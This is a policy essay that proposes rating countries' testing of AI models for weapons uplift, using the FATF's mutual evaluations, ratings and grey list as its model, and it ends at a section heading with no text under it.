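# Rating how well states test AI for weapons risk: the FATF's evaluations and grey list as a model

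## What the FATF does, and what an AI version would rate

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation, and checks how well countries meet them. It publishes its ratings and lists the countries with the most serious gaps, and banks consult these lists when they judge risk. An AI version of the FATF would rate states on how well they find out whether the AI models within their reach would help someone build a weapon, and how well they act on the answer. No international body appears to do this as of November 2026, so any description of one is a proposal based on analogy.

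### The FATF in outline

The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, created the FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989 (FATF 2019). It has 40 members (Austrian Ministry of Finance, *Financial Action Task Force*). It published its first 40 Recommendations in 1990. The Recommendations set out the laws, powers and institutions that a country ought to have. One of them is that countries should make their banks check who their customers are.

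The FATF's forty members cannot cover the world's financial system on their own, since dirty money tends to move to wherever the checks are weakest. Nine regional bodies cover other jurisdictions. According to *Global Network*, published by the Caribbean body (CFATF), these bodies evaluate their own members, and the whole network includes over 200 jurisdictions. These include territories such as the British Virgin Islands as well as states.

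The FATF checks a country through a "mutual evaluation", a peer review by experts from other countries that takes up to 18 months. The experts read the country's laws, visit it, question its officials and draft a report, which the FATF's members then discuss and adopt at a meeting called the Plenary. According to *Mutual Evaluations*, the FATF's public guide to the process, a country counts as compliant only if it can prove to the other members that it is.

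The report gives two sets of ratings. Technical compliance covers whether the country has the laws and institutions that the 40 Recommendations require. Effectiveness covers whether the system achieves results, which assessors grade from high to low on eleven defined "immediate outcomes". If a country passes an excellent law that makes banks report suspicious payments but nobody reads the reports, it will do well on the first rating and badly on the second. The FATF used to concentrate on the law and changed its emphasis after it saw that having the right laws was not enough.

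Assessors also adjust their expectations to the risks a country faces, so they don't expect the same of a small farming economy as of a banking centre. According to the FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*, the current round of evaluations began in 2024 and will run on a six-year cycle, compared with an average of ten years for earlier rounds.

The FATF evaluates powerful countries too. At its October 2026 meeting the Plenary adopted reports on Mexico and the United States, which the FATF will publish in December, as ANI reported in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. At the same meeting the FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in the world's least developed countries had been rated as having low effectiveness. This probably reflects poverty as much as neglect. An AI version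 would run into the same difficulty sooner, because few governments, rich or poor, employ people who can test an advanced model.

The FATF also keeps two lists. The "grey list" holds countries with serious weaknesses that have agreed to an action plan with deadlines. The "black list" holds the worst cases, for which the FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* calls for extra checks on transactions and, at the extreme, countermeasures. The grey list had 22 names in the FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring 19 June 2026* (2026), after a Plenary added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq and removed Algeria and Namibia (FATF, 2026). On 30 October the FATF removed four more and added none, which leaves 18. The black list still consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to the National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

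Countries respond to being named. *"Black and grey" lists*, by Madagascar's financial intelligence unit, SAMIFIN, reports that by October 2024 the FATF had publicly identified 112 jurisdictions and released 85 of them, about three quarters, after reforms. SAMIFIN takes this as proof that listing works. It is good evidence that governments finish the plans they sign, but much weaker evidence that less dirty money moves afterwards, because the FATF itself decides when a plan is complete.

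### What "uplift" means

Governments would have to detect uplift, the AI counterpart of dirty money. Uplift is how much an AI model adds to a person's ability to do something.

Suppose a hundred people who have never baked try to make a soufflé. Fifty may use cookbooks and the internet, and the other fifty may also phone a pastry chef. If ten people in the first group succeed and twenty-five in the second, the success rate is 20 per cent without the chef and 50 per cent with the chef, so the chef's uplift is 30 percentage points. A chef who only repeated information from the cookbooks would give hardly any uplift. Uplift therefore depends on what people could do without the chef, and a chef who greatly helps beginners may be of no use to professionals.

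Uplift testing is an attempt to estimate that difference for harmful tasks, here making or using biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. Nobody lets volunteers attempt the real thing, so testers use harmless stand-ins and partial measures. The cheapest is a set of exam questions. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 expert-written chemistry questions developed with the US government's testing centre. Scale ran about 30 leading models on it. They answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale's research lead said the aim was to study how much uplift a novice can get. But the models answered alone, with no novices and no comparison group, so the accuracy figures measure what the models know more than how much they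 help a novice.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) discusses an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a government can conclude more when a model fails a test of dangerous knowledge than when it passes. A model that fails is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since a model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti proposes starting with the evidence that would persuade a sceptical minister, such as a randomised trial with non-experts, and working backwards to practical tests.

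The reassuring half of his argument also needs care. Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes in the wording of prompts can shift a model's score considerably, so a model may fail a test only because the testers did not bring out its full ability. The UK's own institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. This matters for a rating scheme because a government could test diligently, using the best methods available, and still reach the wrong conclusion.

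A national AI weapons-risk assessment is a government's own judgement, based partly on such tests, of how much the models available in its country help people to make or use weapons. These include models built abroad, because some developers publish their models as "open weights", which anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute, the British testing body, found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Even a country with no AI laboratory therefore has capable models to assess a few months after the leading countries do.

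An AI version of the FATF would rate a government's testing, not the models or the companies. The FATF similarly grades a country's defences and leaves the policing of individual banks to that country's supervisors. A state that hosts very dangerous models could earn a high rating if it tested them well and acted on the results. Just as the FATF adjusts its expectations to a country's risks, an AI version might expect a state with no developers to do little more than interpret other people's tests competently.

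### Who tests for governments now

A testing body here is the public institution that does or commissions a country's uplift testing. The best known is Britain's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the science ministry. It was set up in November 2023 and mainly examines advanced models before their developers release them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way and note that several other national institutes use its testing software.

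They also write that the institute's weak point is its lack of legal power to make a company hand over a model. Citing Politico, they report that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access was restored after 17 days. An evaluator visiting during that time would have been rating Britain on a decision made by the US government. Even without such an interruption, Britain would be an odd case on the FATF's two scales, because its legal basis is thin but its practice mostly works, the reverse of the country with good laws and unread reports.

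The American centre has the developers in its own country but far less money than its British counterpart. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it sits inside the Commerce Department. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. The centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence the findings, while others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and funding. An outside assessor would struggle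 to rate a testing body that does not publish, unless the government opened its files.

Beyond these two, the European Union has a Safety Unit in its AI Office, France has an institute called INESIA, and Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Australia run institutes or programmes. The EU's office differs somewhat from the others because it works under a statute. The EU AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the office helps revise that threshold.

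Most of these bodies meet in a network that ten members founded in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although Chinese companies made both of the open models in the British comparison. The group began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its work has also shifted toward measurement. The network released its first *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026.

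That document concerns automated evaluations, which score a model's answers item by item without direct human judgement, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains. Such guidance suits question sets like DualChem. It is less useful for trials in which people attempt a task with and without a model, the kind of test that measures uplift directly.

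The network's published purpose does not include members inspecting one another. The closest thing to peer contact is bilateral. The UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits the two governments to share information on the risks of advanced models and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. If mutual evaluation of AI testing ever begins, pairs like this one are a likely starting point, because the assessors would already know how the other side works.

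### Wider forums, and the proposal that names the FATF

Broader diplomatic efforts have so far produced statements and forums. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and the following month the UN General Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI, which is meant to summarise research rather than grade governments. The most recent effort is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), a report by the Turkish broadcaster NTV based on a Canadian government statement, lists the first state signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, alongside companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories promise, among other things, a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks.

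A rating scheme would first need a common framework, and the evaluations should cover malicious use, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). It also reports that the French presidency gave no timetable and no sanctions. The French group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which is a reasonable position but would make it harder to hold them all to one standard.

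Three years earlier, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper with authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, had set out something more ambitious. It described four institutions that the world might need: a commission to build scientific consensus, a collaborative to spread access to AI, a joint safety research project, and an "Advanced AI Governance Organization". The governance organisation would set standards, help states adopt them and possibly monitor compliance. The paper names the FATF as a precedent for this organisation, along with the bodies that oversee civil aviation and nuclear energy.

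The FATF's monitoring is more intrusive than self-reporting but less intrusive than direct inspection. Under the Paris climate agreement, states report on themselves. Under the most intrusive system for AI, inspectors might visit large data centres, much as nuclear inspectors visit reactors. The FATF examines whether a government has adopted good rules, and to some extent whether it enforces them, without examining the regulated firms directly. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder to reach as monitoring becomes more intrusive, which is a good argument for starting at the FATF's intermediate level. They also observe that many countries outside the FATF's membership adopt its standards because they see them as in their own interest.

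They also raise two useful doubts. International standards take a long time to write, and a frontier model is outdated and widely available within a year, so a slow standard may end up governing the wrong models. A club of like-minded states can decide faster, but they worry that it would find it harder to bring in others later. The FATF's history is somewhat reassuring on the second point, since it began with the G7 and now reaches most of the world. But that expansion had more than thirty years to happen, and the countries that stayed outside could not match the financial weight of the FATF's members. An AI club without China would face an outsider with strong models of its own.

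Of the four institutions, the commission has come closest to existing, as the UN panel. The governance organisation does not exist yet, though proposals for agreements with real obligations have multiplied. Most of those that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed in early 2025 would regulate models above a threshold of training computation, with suggested thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. They recommend a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes could order a pause in development. The proposal most like a FATF for AI, made by Robert Trager and others in 2023, would certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies.

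Certification of that kind assesses whether a country's oversight of AI developers is adequate. A rating of weapons-risk testing would be narrower, and perhaps easier to agree on, because a government can accept that it should know what a model helps people do without accepting any particular rule about what companies may build. But assessors would need a written standard to rate against, and none exists. The network's guidance explains how to run an automated test well, but an assessor would need to know which tests a government must run, on which models, and what it must do when a result is bad.

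## Writing the requirements that countries are checked against

The FATF sets out its standard in 40 Recommendations, which Interpretive Notes explain. The Methodology, the manual for assessors, breaks each Recommendation into numbered criteria that assessors can check against a country's laws. The Recommendations are deliberately loose because the FATF holds that countries' legal and financial systems differ too much for every country to take identical measures, so each adapts the standard to its circumstances. The criteria are more specific, but most still set what a country must be able to do and let it choose how.

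After going through the criteria, assessors give the country one of four technical-compliance ratings for each Recommendation. A country is compliant if it has no shortcomings, largely compliant if it has only minor ones, partially compliant if they are moderate and non-compliant if they are major. Assessors weigh each shortcoming by how much it matters in that country rather than counting the criteria met. One serious gap can therefore make a country non-compliant even if it meets every other criterion, while a gap in the rules for a kind of business that hardly exists there may barely affect the rating.

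### Recommendation 1

Recommendation 1 is the best model for an AI version because it requires a country to identify and assess its own risks of money laundering and terrorist financing. The country must then put its effort where those risks are highest. In 2020 the FATF extended the duty to the financing of weapons proliferation.

A country can show that it meets most of the criteria by producing a document. It must have assessed its risks, which it proves by producing the assessment. It must have chosen an authority or committee to coordinate the work, so an assessor looks for the decree that set one up. It must keep the assessment up to date, which the dates on successive versions will show. It must have a way to pass the results to the agencies and banks that need them, and it must use them when it decides where to assign money and staff. Further criteria say that the country must require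 banks to assess their own risks and write them down.

Suppose a country published a careful risk assessment in 2016, under a committee created by decree, and sent it to every bank, but has never revised it. The country meets most of the criteria but fails the one on keeping the assessment up to date. If its economy has barely changed, assessors might call this a minor shortcoming and rate it largely compliant. If it has since become a centre for cryptocurrency trading, the gap is much more serious, and partially compliant would be a fair rating. The quality of the assessment and whether anyone acted on it count mainly towards the effectiveness rating.

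The FATF also limits what kinds of document count. A few duties, such as checking who a customer is, must be in law. For banks' other duties, a country may use "enforceable means", which include regulations and some official guidelines, provided that a competent authority issues them in mandatory language and can punish those who ignore them. Voluntary promises by the banking industry don't qualify.

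### A draft for uplift testing

The seven requirements below illustrate how the same method could work for uplift testing. No body has adopted them. Several are Recommendation 1 with AI models in place of dirty money. A scheme could treat all seven as criteria under one Recommendation with a single rating.

1. The government names a testing body and gives it duties and money. A statute, decree or ministerial order would prove this, together with a line in the budget.
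2. The government writes a national AI weapons-risk assessment and revises it every year, or sooner if a much more capable model appears. The proof is the dated assessment, or a summary if the full text is secret.
3. The testing body can compel a developer to give it access to a model, before release as well as after. The proof is a section of a law that sets a penalty for refusal.
4. The government has a written capability threshold for each kind of weapon, meaning a test result that it has decided in advance to treat as too dangerous. The proof is an official document older than the tests it governs.
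5. The testing body runs trials that compare people with and without the model whenever cheaper tests cannot rule out serious uplift. Its written test protocol would prove this.
6. The testing body's remit covers foreign models and open-weight models. The founding order would normally show this.
7. When a model crosses the threshold, a named official must act within a fixed time. The proof is a law that gives the official, the deadline and the available measures, such as delaying a release.

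The date on the threshold matters because a government that has already seen the results can always choose a threshold that the model has not crossed. The duty to act also has to account for how a model is released. A government can order a company to restrict a model that runs on the company's own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. For open-weight models, the law would need other measures, such as warning health authorities or tightening checks on firms that sell synthetic DNA.

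### How three existing instruments would do

The European Commission probably has the strongest legal powers to test AI models in 2026. Since 2 August it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model through the developer's interface or, if necessary, to the source code. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

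The Act therefore meets the requirement for a named body, because the Commission's AI Office does this work. It also meets most of the requirement for access. However, it does not cover research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission's power over an unreleased model is open to argument, and the months before release are when a testing body most wants access. The Act also covers foreign developers who sell in Europe, and open-weight models if they pose systemic risk, which achieves most of the sixth requirement's purpose.

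The other four requirements are harder to find in the Act. It has no capability threshold for weapons. Its 10^25 threshold measures the size of a training run, not what the model can help people do, and the code of practice that accompanies the Act lets developers define their own levels of acceptable risk. Each developer must assess the risk of its own model, but the Commission has no duty to assess the combined risk from all the models on the European market. Developers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, but the Act does not prescribe trials with people. The Commission may order a recall but does not have to. The Act's preamble lists easier development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the possible dangers of these models, but an assessor would want that in an article.

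Illinois has taken another route, with a law on auditing AI developers. An audit gives an outsider compulsory access to a company, which partly meets the access requirement. But it checks whether the company has followed its own procedures or the law's, while a government would still need to find out for itself how much a model helps someone build a weapon. An audit duty also does not create a testing body or a national assessment, or specify what a government must do about a bad result. Because Illinois is only one state, the federal government could not claim much credit for the law unless developers followed it across the country, as companies sometimes do when one state regulates first.

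The White House accord of 29 September 2026 would meet none of the seven requirements. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, and according to the Associated Press it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could be useful inside the companies, but the accord is voluntary, so under the FATF's approach it would not count as proof of a legal duty. It also covers what companies do about their own models, not what the government tests. When judging effectiveness, an assessor could still consider whether the companies keep their promises.

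Assessors rate countries rather than individual instruments, so the United States would also get credit for its testing centre at the Commerce Department. That probably meets the first requirement, at least on paper. The EU might be rated partially compliant, and the United States somewhere between partially compliant and non-compliant. These guesses depend heavily on whether assessors treat the lack of a written threshold as a moderate gap or a major one. A government marked down for lacking a threshold could fairly point out that nobody has yet shown where it should be.

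The FATF evaluates EU member states one by one, but the power to demand access belongs to the Commission. Evaluators assessing France would have to decide whether to credit it with a power it cannot use on its own.

### A rating from public documents

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, has already used documents to grade countries on a related subject. It assesses how ready 24 countries, including the United States, China, Britain, India and Ethiopia, are to handle the risks of advanced AI. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work. The assessment has six dimensions, among them technical safety and evaluation, and verification and compliance. These contain 22 indicators based on 130 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a country has a national AI safety institute. For each fact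 the researchers recorded a document, its date and its web address.

Each country gets a tier for each indicator, from S at the top through A, B and C to D, based on fixed combinations of facts rather than a total score. The indicator on red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) uses four facts: whether domestic institutions have published red-team results for specific models, whether the country has arrangements for safety assessment before release, whether domestic institutions have published evaluations of whole systems or of agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks), and whether officials have issued guidance on methods. The first three together earn an S, and the first and third are enough for an A.

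The results for testing were modest. The World Internet Conference treats S and A as "relatively stable arrangements", and these made up 34 per cent of all the tiers that countries received under technical safety and evaluation, 36 per cent under verification and compliance, and 51 per cent under laws and institutions. Fewer than 40 per cent of the countries reached S or A on red teaming, just over 40 per cent did on independent verification, and only six of the 24 did on reporting incidents.

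The researchers say the exercise should not be read as "a judgment or ranking of any country's AI governance capacity". They publish no overall scores and list countries alphabetically within income groups. This is sensible, though readers can still make a ranking by counting the tiers. The FATF doesn't publish an overall score either, but its reports still have consequences.

The fixed rules have an advantage over the FATF's scale, because two researchers with the same facts must reach the same tier. But they also produce some odd results. "Domestic institutions" include companies, so a country whose AI firms publish detailed safety reports can earn an A for red teaming even if its government tests nothing. A government that requires a safety assessment before release and issues official guidance, but keeps every result secret, gets a B. That may not matter for most purposes, but it matters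 a lot for weapons testing, because a careful government would withhold those results. The four facts also don't cover what the testing was for.

The indicator on controlling deployment has a different problem. A country can get an A only if a regulator has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI product since 2024, and only five countries met this condition. A country with excellent powers and no occasion to use them stays at B. The FATF avoids this by rating powers under technical compliance and their use under effectiveness, which seems better.

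Public documents can show that a law exists, what it permits, when it came into force and whether an agency has published anything under it. They are also easy to check, and researchers can use them to assess countries that would never invite an assessor in. But they cannot show whether a developer complied when the testing body asked for a model, or whether the body's staff were able to test it. A "No" is also ambiguous, because it meant that the researchers had found no evidence in the sources they listed, and they acknowledge that countries differ in how much they disclose. A government can therefore improve its grade by publishing more, without testing any better. This incentive to publish is mostly good, except where publication would help someone build a weapon.

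The FATF's review of technical compliance also relies largely on documents, but the country's own officials submit them and can challenge mistakes in the draft. Independent researchers could produce a first version of an AI rating without a treaty, much as the World Internet Conference did. Governments that disliked their grades would then have a reason to submit the missing documents.

### How much detail to write down

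A detailed standard is easier to check than a general one. If the text requires a trial with at least a hundred novices for every model trained with more than 10^25 operations, an assessor needs only the list of models and the trial reports. But developers may soon reach the same capability with less computation, and dangerous models would then fall outside the rule even in a fully compliant country. A general standard, such as "countries should adequately test advanced models for weapons uplift", stays current for longer, but any government can say that its testing is adequate.

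Detailed requirements also take work to keep up to date. The FATF amended its Methodology in December 2025 and again in June 2026. In June 2026 it also updated Recommendation 6, which deals with financial sanctions against terrorists, so that the sanctions do not block humanitarian aid. The UN Security Council had adopted the first of the two resolutions behind that change in December 2022, so the FATF took three and a half years to bring its text into line with a rule that already bound its members. Frequent amendment also makes ratings harder to compare. The FATF still applies its 2013 Methodology to countries in the previous round while it evaluates others under the 2022 version, so two countries can be rated in the same year on different criteria.

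Ordinary technical standards change even more slowly. Fort (2024) notes in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that the main international committee on AI standards typically revises its texts every five years, although it can start sooner. Fort compares three groups that might write standards for advanced AI. A small group of like-minded countries would be quick and expert but have little legitimacy elsewhere. A group that included both the United States and China would do moderately well on speed and legitimacy. A global committee would have the most legitimacy but be slow and short of expertise.

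Fort would also leave safety thresholds to the like-minded group, because they depend on how much risk a country will accept, but thinks the United States and China might agree on procedures. This suggests splitting the draft in two. Most of the seven requirements are procedural, such as naming a body or setting a deadline for action, and China could accept them without agreeing with other countries on how dangerous a given model is. A broad group could adopt these as a short general text and seldom change it. A smaller technical group could keep the details of test methods in an annex and revise it every six months. Each evaluation would use the version in force on the day the assessors arrived.

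The threshold is the hardest requirement to write. The general text could require every country to set its own, much as Recommendation 1 requires a risk assessment without dictating its conclusions. But a government could then comply on paper by setting its threshold so high that no model would ever reach it. The technical group could instead set a minimum standard, which would close that gap but might drive away the governments that Fort expects to disagree about risk. It seems better to start by having each country set and publish its own threshold, since assessors could at least compare them and ask a government with an unusually high one to explain it.

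## How the FATF judges whether a system works

The FATF defines effectiveness as the extent to which a country achieves a set of defined outcomes. Assessors form an overall judgement of this, whereas for technical compliance they tick off criteria. In the Methodology, the FATF (2022) warns them not to treat its questions as a checklist. The country again has to prove that its system works, and if it produces no evidence, the assessors have to conclude that it doesn't. These rules come from the February 2024 text. The FATF has since amended the Methodology, most recently in October 2026, but has kept the eleven outcomes.

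### Eleven outcomes and the questions under them

The immediate outcomes describe what an effective country achieves:

1. The government understands its money-laundering and terrorist-financing risks, and its agencies work together against them.
2. The country gives other countries useful information and evidence, and asks for theirs.
3. Supervisors oversee banks, other financial firms and cryptocurrency businesses, which check their customers and report suspicious transactions.
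4. Supervisors do the same for businesses outside finance, such as estate agents and lawyers.
5. Criminals cannot hide behind companies and trusts, because the authorities can find out who owns them.
6. Investigators use financial intelligence.
7. The authorities investigate and prosecute money launderers, and courts punish them.
8. The state confiscates the proceeds of crime.
9. The authorities investigate and prosecute people who finance terrorism, and courts punish them.
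10. Terrorists cannot raise, move or use money.
11. People who help to spread weapons of mass destruction cannot raise, move or use money, in line with UN Security Council resolutions.

The FATF places three broader goals and an objective above these. The objective is to protect the financial system and the wider economy and so contribute to safety and security. Assessors do not rate the goals or the objective.

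For each immediate outcome, the FATF first describes an effective system, which serves as the benchmark. It then lists the "core issues", the questions that assessors must answer. Finally, it suggests useful evidence and factors, such as staffing, that might explain a good or bad result.

Under outcome 8, for example, the benchmark is a country that makes crime unprofitable by taking criminals' profits. Assessors consider four core issues: whether the country treats confiscation as a policy goal, how well it confiscates assets at home and abroad, how it deals with undeclared cash at the border, and whether the results match its main risks. As evidence, the country might offer its most significant cases, the number of prosecutions in which it sought confiscation, and the value of what it froze, confiscated and returned to victims. If the results are poor, assessors look for the cause, such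 as investigators starting to trace money too late in a case.

Assessors use statistics, individual cases and the explanations that officials give during the visit, and they check each against the others. For example, they can learn little from a figure of 40 confiscations until they know from the case files whether the money came from street dealers or from the head of a trafficking network. The FATF does not insist on particular statistics, because countries collect different data, and it tells assessors to be especially cautious about comparing numbers between countries.

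Voluntary codes and non-binding guidance can count as evidence if they help the system work, even though they cannot meet the legal requirements for technical compliance. But assessors ignore any law that was not in force by the end of their visit.

Before the visit, assessors and the country identify the higher-risk issues to examine most closely. Assessors also label each part of the financial sector, and each kind of business outside it, as highly, moderately or less important. In a country where foreign criminals buy a lot of property, weak supervision of estate agents would hurt the rating more than weak supervision of a tiny insurance industry. The FATF has put more emphasis on major risks in the current round so that countries do not concentrate on low-risk areas where convictions are easier to get.

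### From the evidence to a rating

Assessors summarise their conclusion on each outcome with one of four ratings.

| Rating | How far the country achieves the outcome | Improvements it needs |
|---|---|---|
| High | To a very large extent | Minor |
| Substantial | To a large extent | Moderate |
| Moderate | To some extent | Major |
| Low | Not at all, or to a negligible extent | Fundamental |

A country rated "moderate" needs major improvements, although the name sounds like a pass. The FATF has no formula for telling a moderate improvement from a major one. As with technical compliance, assessors weigh weaknesses instead of counting them, but when they rate effectiveness, strengths in one area may make up for weaknesses in another. They must explain in the report how much weight they gave each core issue.

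Some outcomes depend on a sequence of steps. Under outcome 7, the authorities must investigate and then prosecute launderers, and courts must then punish them. Suppose police in one country investigate 200 cases a year and prosecutors take 150 to court, but judges convict in only five. That country barely achieves the outcome. A country with 20 investigations and 15 convictions could deserve a better rating, especially if those convicted include the people who launder money for its main drug gangs.

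The technical ratings also affect the judgement. The FATF considers it unlikely that a country with weak laws will have an effective system, and assessors who conclude otherwise must justify their conclusion in detail. Britain's AI testing mostly works in practice but has little basis in law, so assessors who rated it effective would have to do the same.

### Outcome 1 in Belgium

Outcome 1 is the FATF outcome closest to what an AI regime would rate, because it concerns whether a government understands a risk and acts on what it knows. Only the first of its six core issues is about how well the country identifies and understands its risks. The others cover whether national policies address those risks, whether the country's findings justify the stricter or lighter rules it sets for banks, whether each agency's work matches the risks, whether the agencies cooperate on policy, and whether they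 cooperate in daily operations.

Assessors start from the country's own risk assessment rather than writing a new one, but they do not have to accept it. They check whether the process was rigorous and the conclusions follow from the evidence, and they may compare the assessment with other credible sources. The FATF tells them to concentrate on the large questions and use common sense. If they cannot agree with the government, they explain the disagreement in the report and use their own view of the risks for the rest of the evaluation. Misjudged risks can affect other outcomes, because a supervisor that is wrong about where the risks lie will inspect the wrong firms.

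Belgium and Malaysia were the first FATF members to go through the current round. Assessors spent three weeks in Belgium in January and February 2025, and the FATF published their 309-page report that December. They found that Belgium generally understood its risks satisfactorily and updated its national assessments regularly (FATF, *Belgium's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing*, 2025). The FATF rated Belgium largely compliant with Recommendation 1, which requires those assessments (FATF, *Les mesures de la Belgique pour lutter contre le blanchiment de capitaux*, 2025), but gave it only a moderate rating on outcome 1 (FATF, 2025).

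The five core issues about acting on risks probably explain this. Belgium was only partially compliant with Recommendation 2, on cooperation between national agencies, which is also relevant to outcome 1. The assessors wanted significant improvements in several important risk areas, including the rules on cryptocurrencies. The FATF also warned that Belgium's political system was failing to keep up with increasingly complicated organised crime networks, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Belgium not meeting ML risks from integrated organised crime*. Belgium seems to understand its risks better than it responds to them, but someone who saw only a "moderate" rating on an outcome about understanding risk could easily conclude the opposite.

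Belgium had done better ten years earlier, when FATF's *Belgium's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2015) rated it substantial on outcomes 1 and 2. By 2025 both ratings had fallen to moderate and the other nine had not changed, even though Belgium had reformed its laws in the meantime. The Belgian authorities may have become less effective, or criminals may have become more sophisticated while the authorities did not improve. The FATF also revised its Methodology between the two evaluations, so a harder test may explain part of the fall.

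By 26 May 2026 the FATF (2026) had listed ratings for seven countries under the new Methodology. On outcome 1, Latvia was rated high. Italy, Malaysia, Serbia and Singapore were rated substantial, and Austria and Belgium were rated moderate.

### The gap between laws and results

The FATF rated Belgium compliant or largely compliant with 33 of the 40 Recommendations, the trade news site MoneyLaundering.com reported in *FATF Gives Belgium Mixed Review* (2025). The FATF rated the country's effectiveness as substantial on only two of the eleven outcomes, the use of financial intelligence and the pursuit of terrorist financiers, and high on none.

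Pakistan had a much wider gap in 2022. Its regional body found it compliant or largely compliant with 38 of the 40 Recommendations, but its effectiveness was low on ten outcomes, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Timing may account for part of this, because courts may need years to produce a record of convictions under a law that a parliament can pass in weeks. Regional bodies also tend to update the ratings for laws between full evaluations, but not those for effectiveness.

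In a 2022 report, the FATF reviewed the results of its previous round of evaluations. According to a summary by the compliance-software company Napier AI, it concluded that nearly all countries needed to improve substantially at putting its standards into practice. Most countries rarely investigated or prosecuted money laundering or terrorist financing, and they recovered only a tiny fraction of the proceeds of crime. *Financial Action Task Force publishes report on effectiveness*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, adds that businesses outside finance often knew too little about their risks and that many countries could not reliably find out who really owned a company.

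The seven countries in the May 2026 table did better, though none is among the world's poorest, where the gap tends to be wider. Of their 42 ratings on the first six outcomes, four were high, 20 substantial, 18 moderate and none low. The moderate ratings mean that even these countries needed major improvements in more than two-fifths of the areas assessed.

Their results for supervision are especially uneven. Six of the seven were rated substantial on outcome 3, which covers banks and other financial firms. On outcome 4, which covers estate agents, lawyers and similar businesses, only Singapore was substantial and the other six were moderate. Banks are relatively few and large, and have long had supervisors. A supervisor of estate agents faces thousands of small offices, many of which have never had a money-laundering inspection. The law can impose similar duties on both groups, but enforcing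 them on so many small firms takes many more inspectors.

### Proliferation financing

Outcome 11, which covers proliferation financing, is the part of the FATF's work closest to weapons, but its scope is narrow. The FATF defines proliferation financing risk as only the risk that someone breaches, evades or fails to carry out the financial sanctions in Recommendation 7. These sanctions freeze the assets of people and organisations that the UN Security Council has named, mainly for their links to the weapons programmes of North Korea and Iran.

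Suppose a bank handles a payment for laboratory equipment that a lone buyer will use to make a nerve agent. If neither the buyer nor anyone behind the purchase is on the UN's sanctions list, the payment falls outside the FATF's definition of proliferation financing. It might count as terrorist financing, but only if the buyer had a terrorist purpose. Assessors therefore learn whether a country enforces those sanctions, but much less about whether it stops people from paying for weapons in general.

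FATF assessors may consider proliferation financing only under outcome 11 and parts of four Recommendations, and a weakness there should not lower a country's other ratings. Under outcome 11, they review the country's assessment of its proliferation-financing risks in much the same way as they review its main risk assessment under outcome 1.

Belgium was rated moderate on outcome 11 in both 2015 and 2025, so after ten years a rich country still needed major improvements in enforcing sanctions against people whose names the UN publishes. Enforcement is hard because, although a bank can easily check its customers against a list, a sanctioned organisation will rarely open an account in its own name. It will use a front company, perhaps in a third country, and the bank has to work out who is behind it. A country with poor information about company ownership, the subject of outcome 5, will struggle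 with outcome 11 too.

### Do the ratings measure crime prevented?

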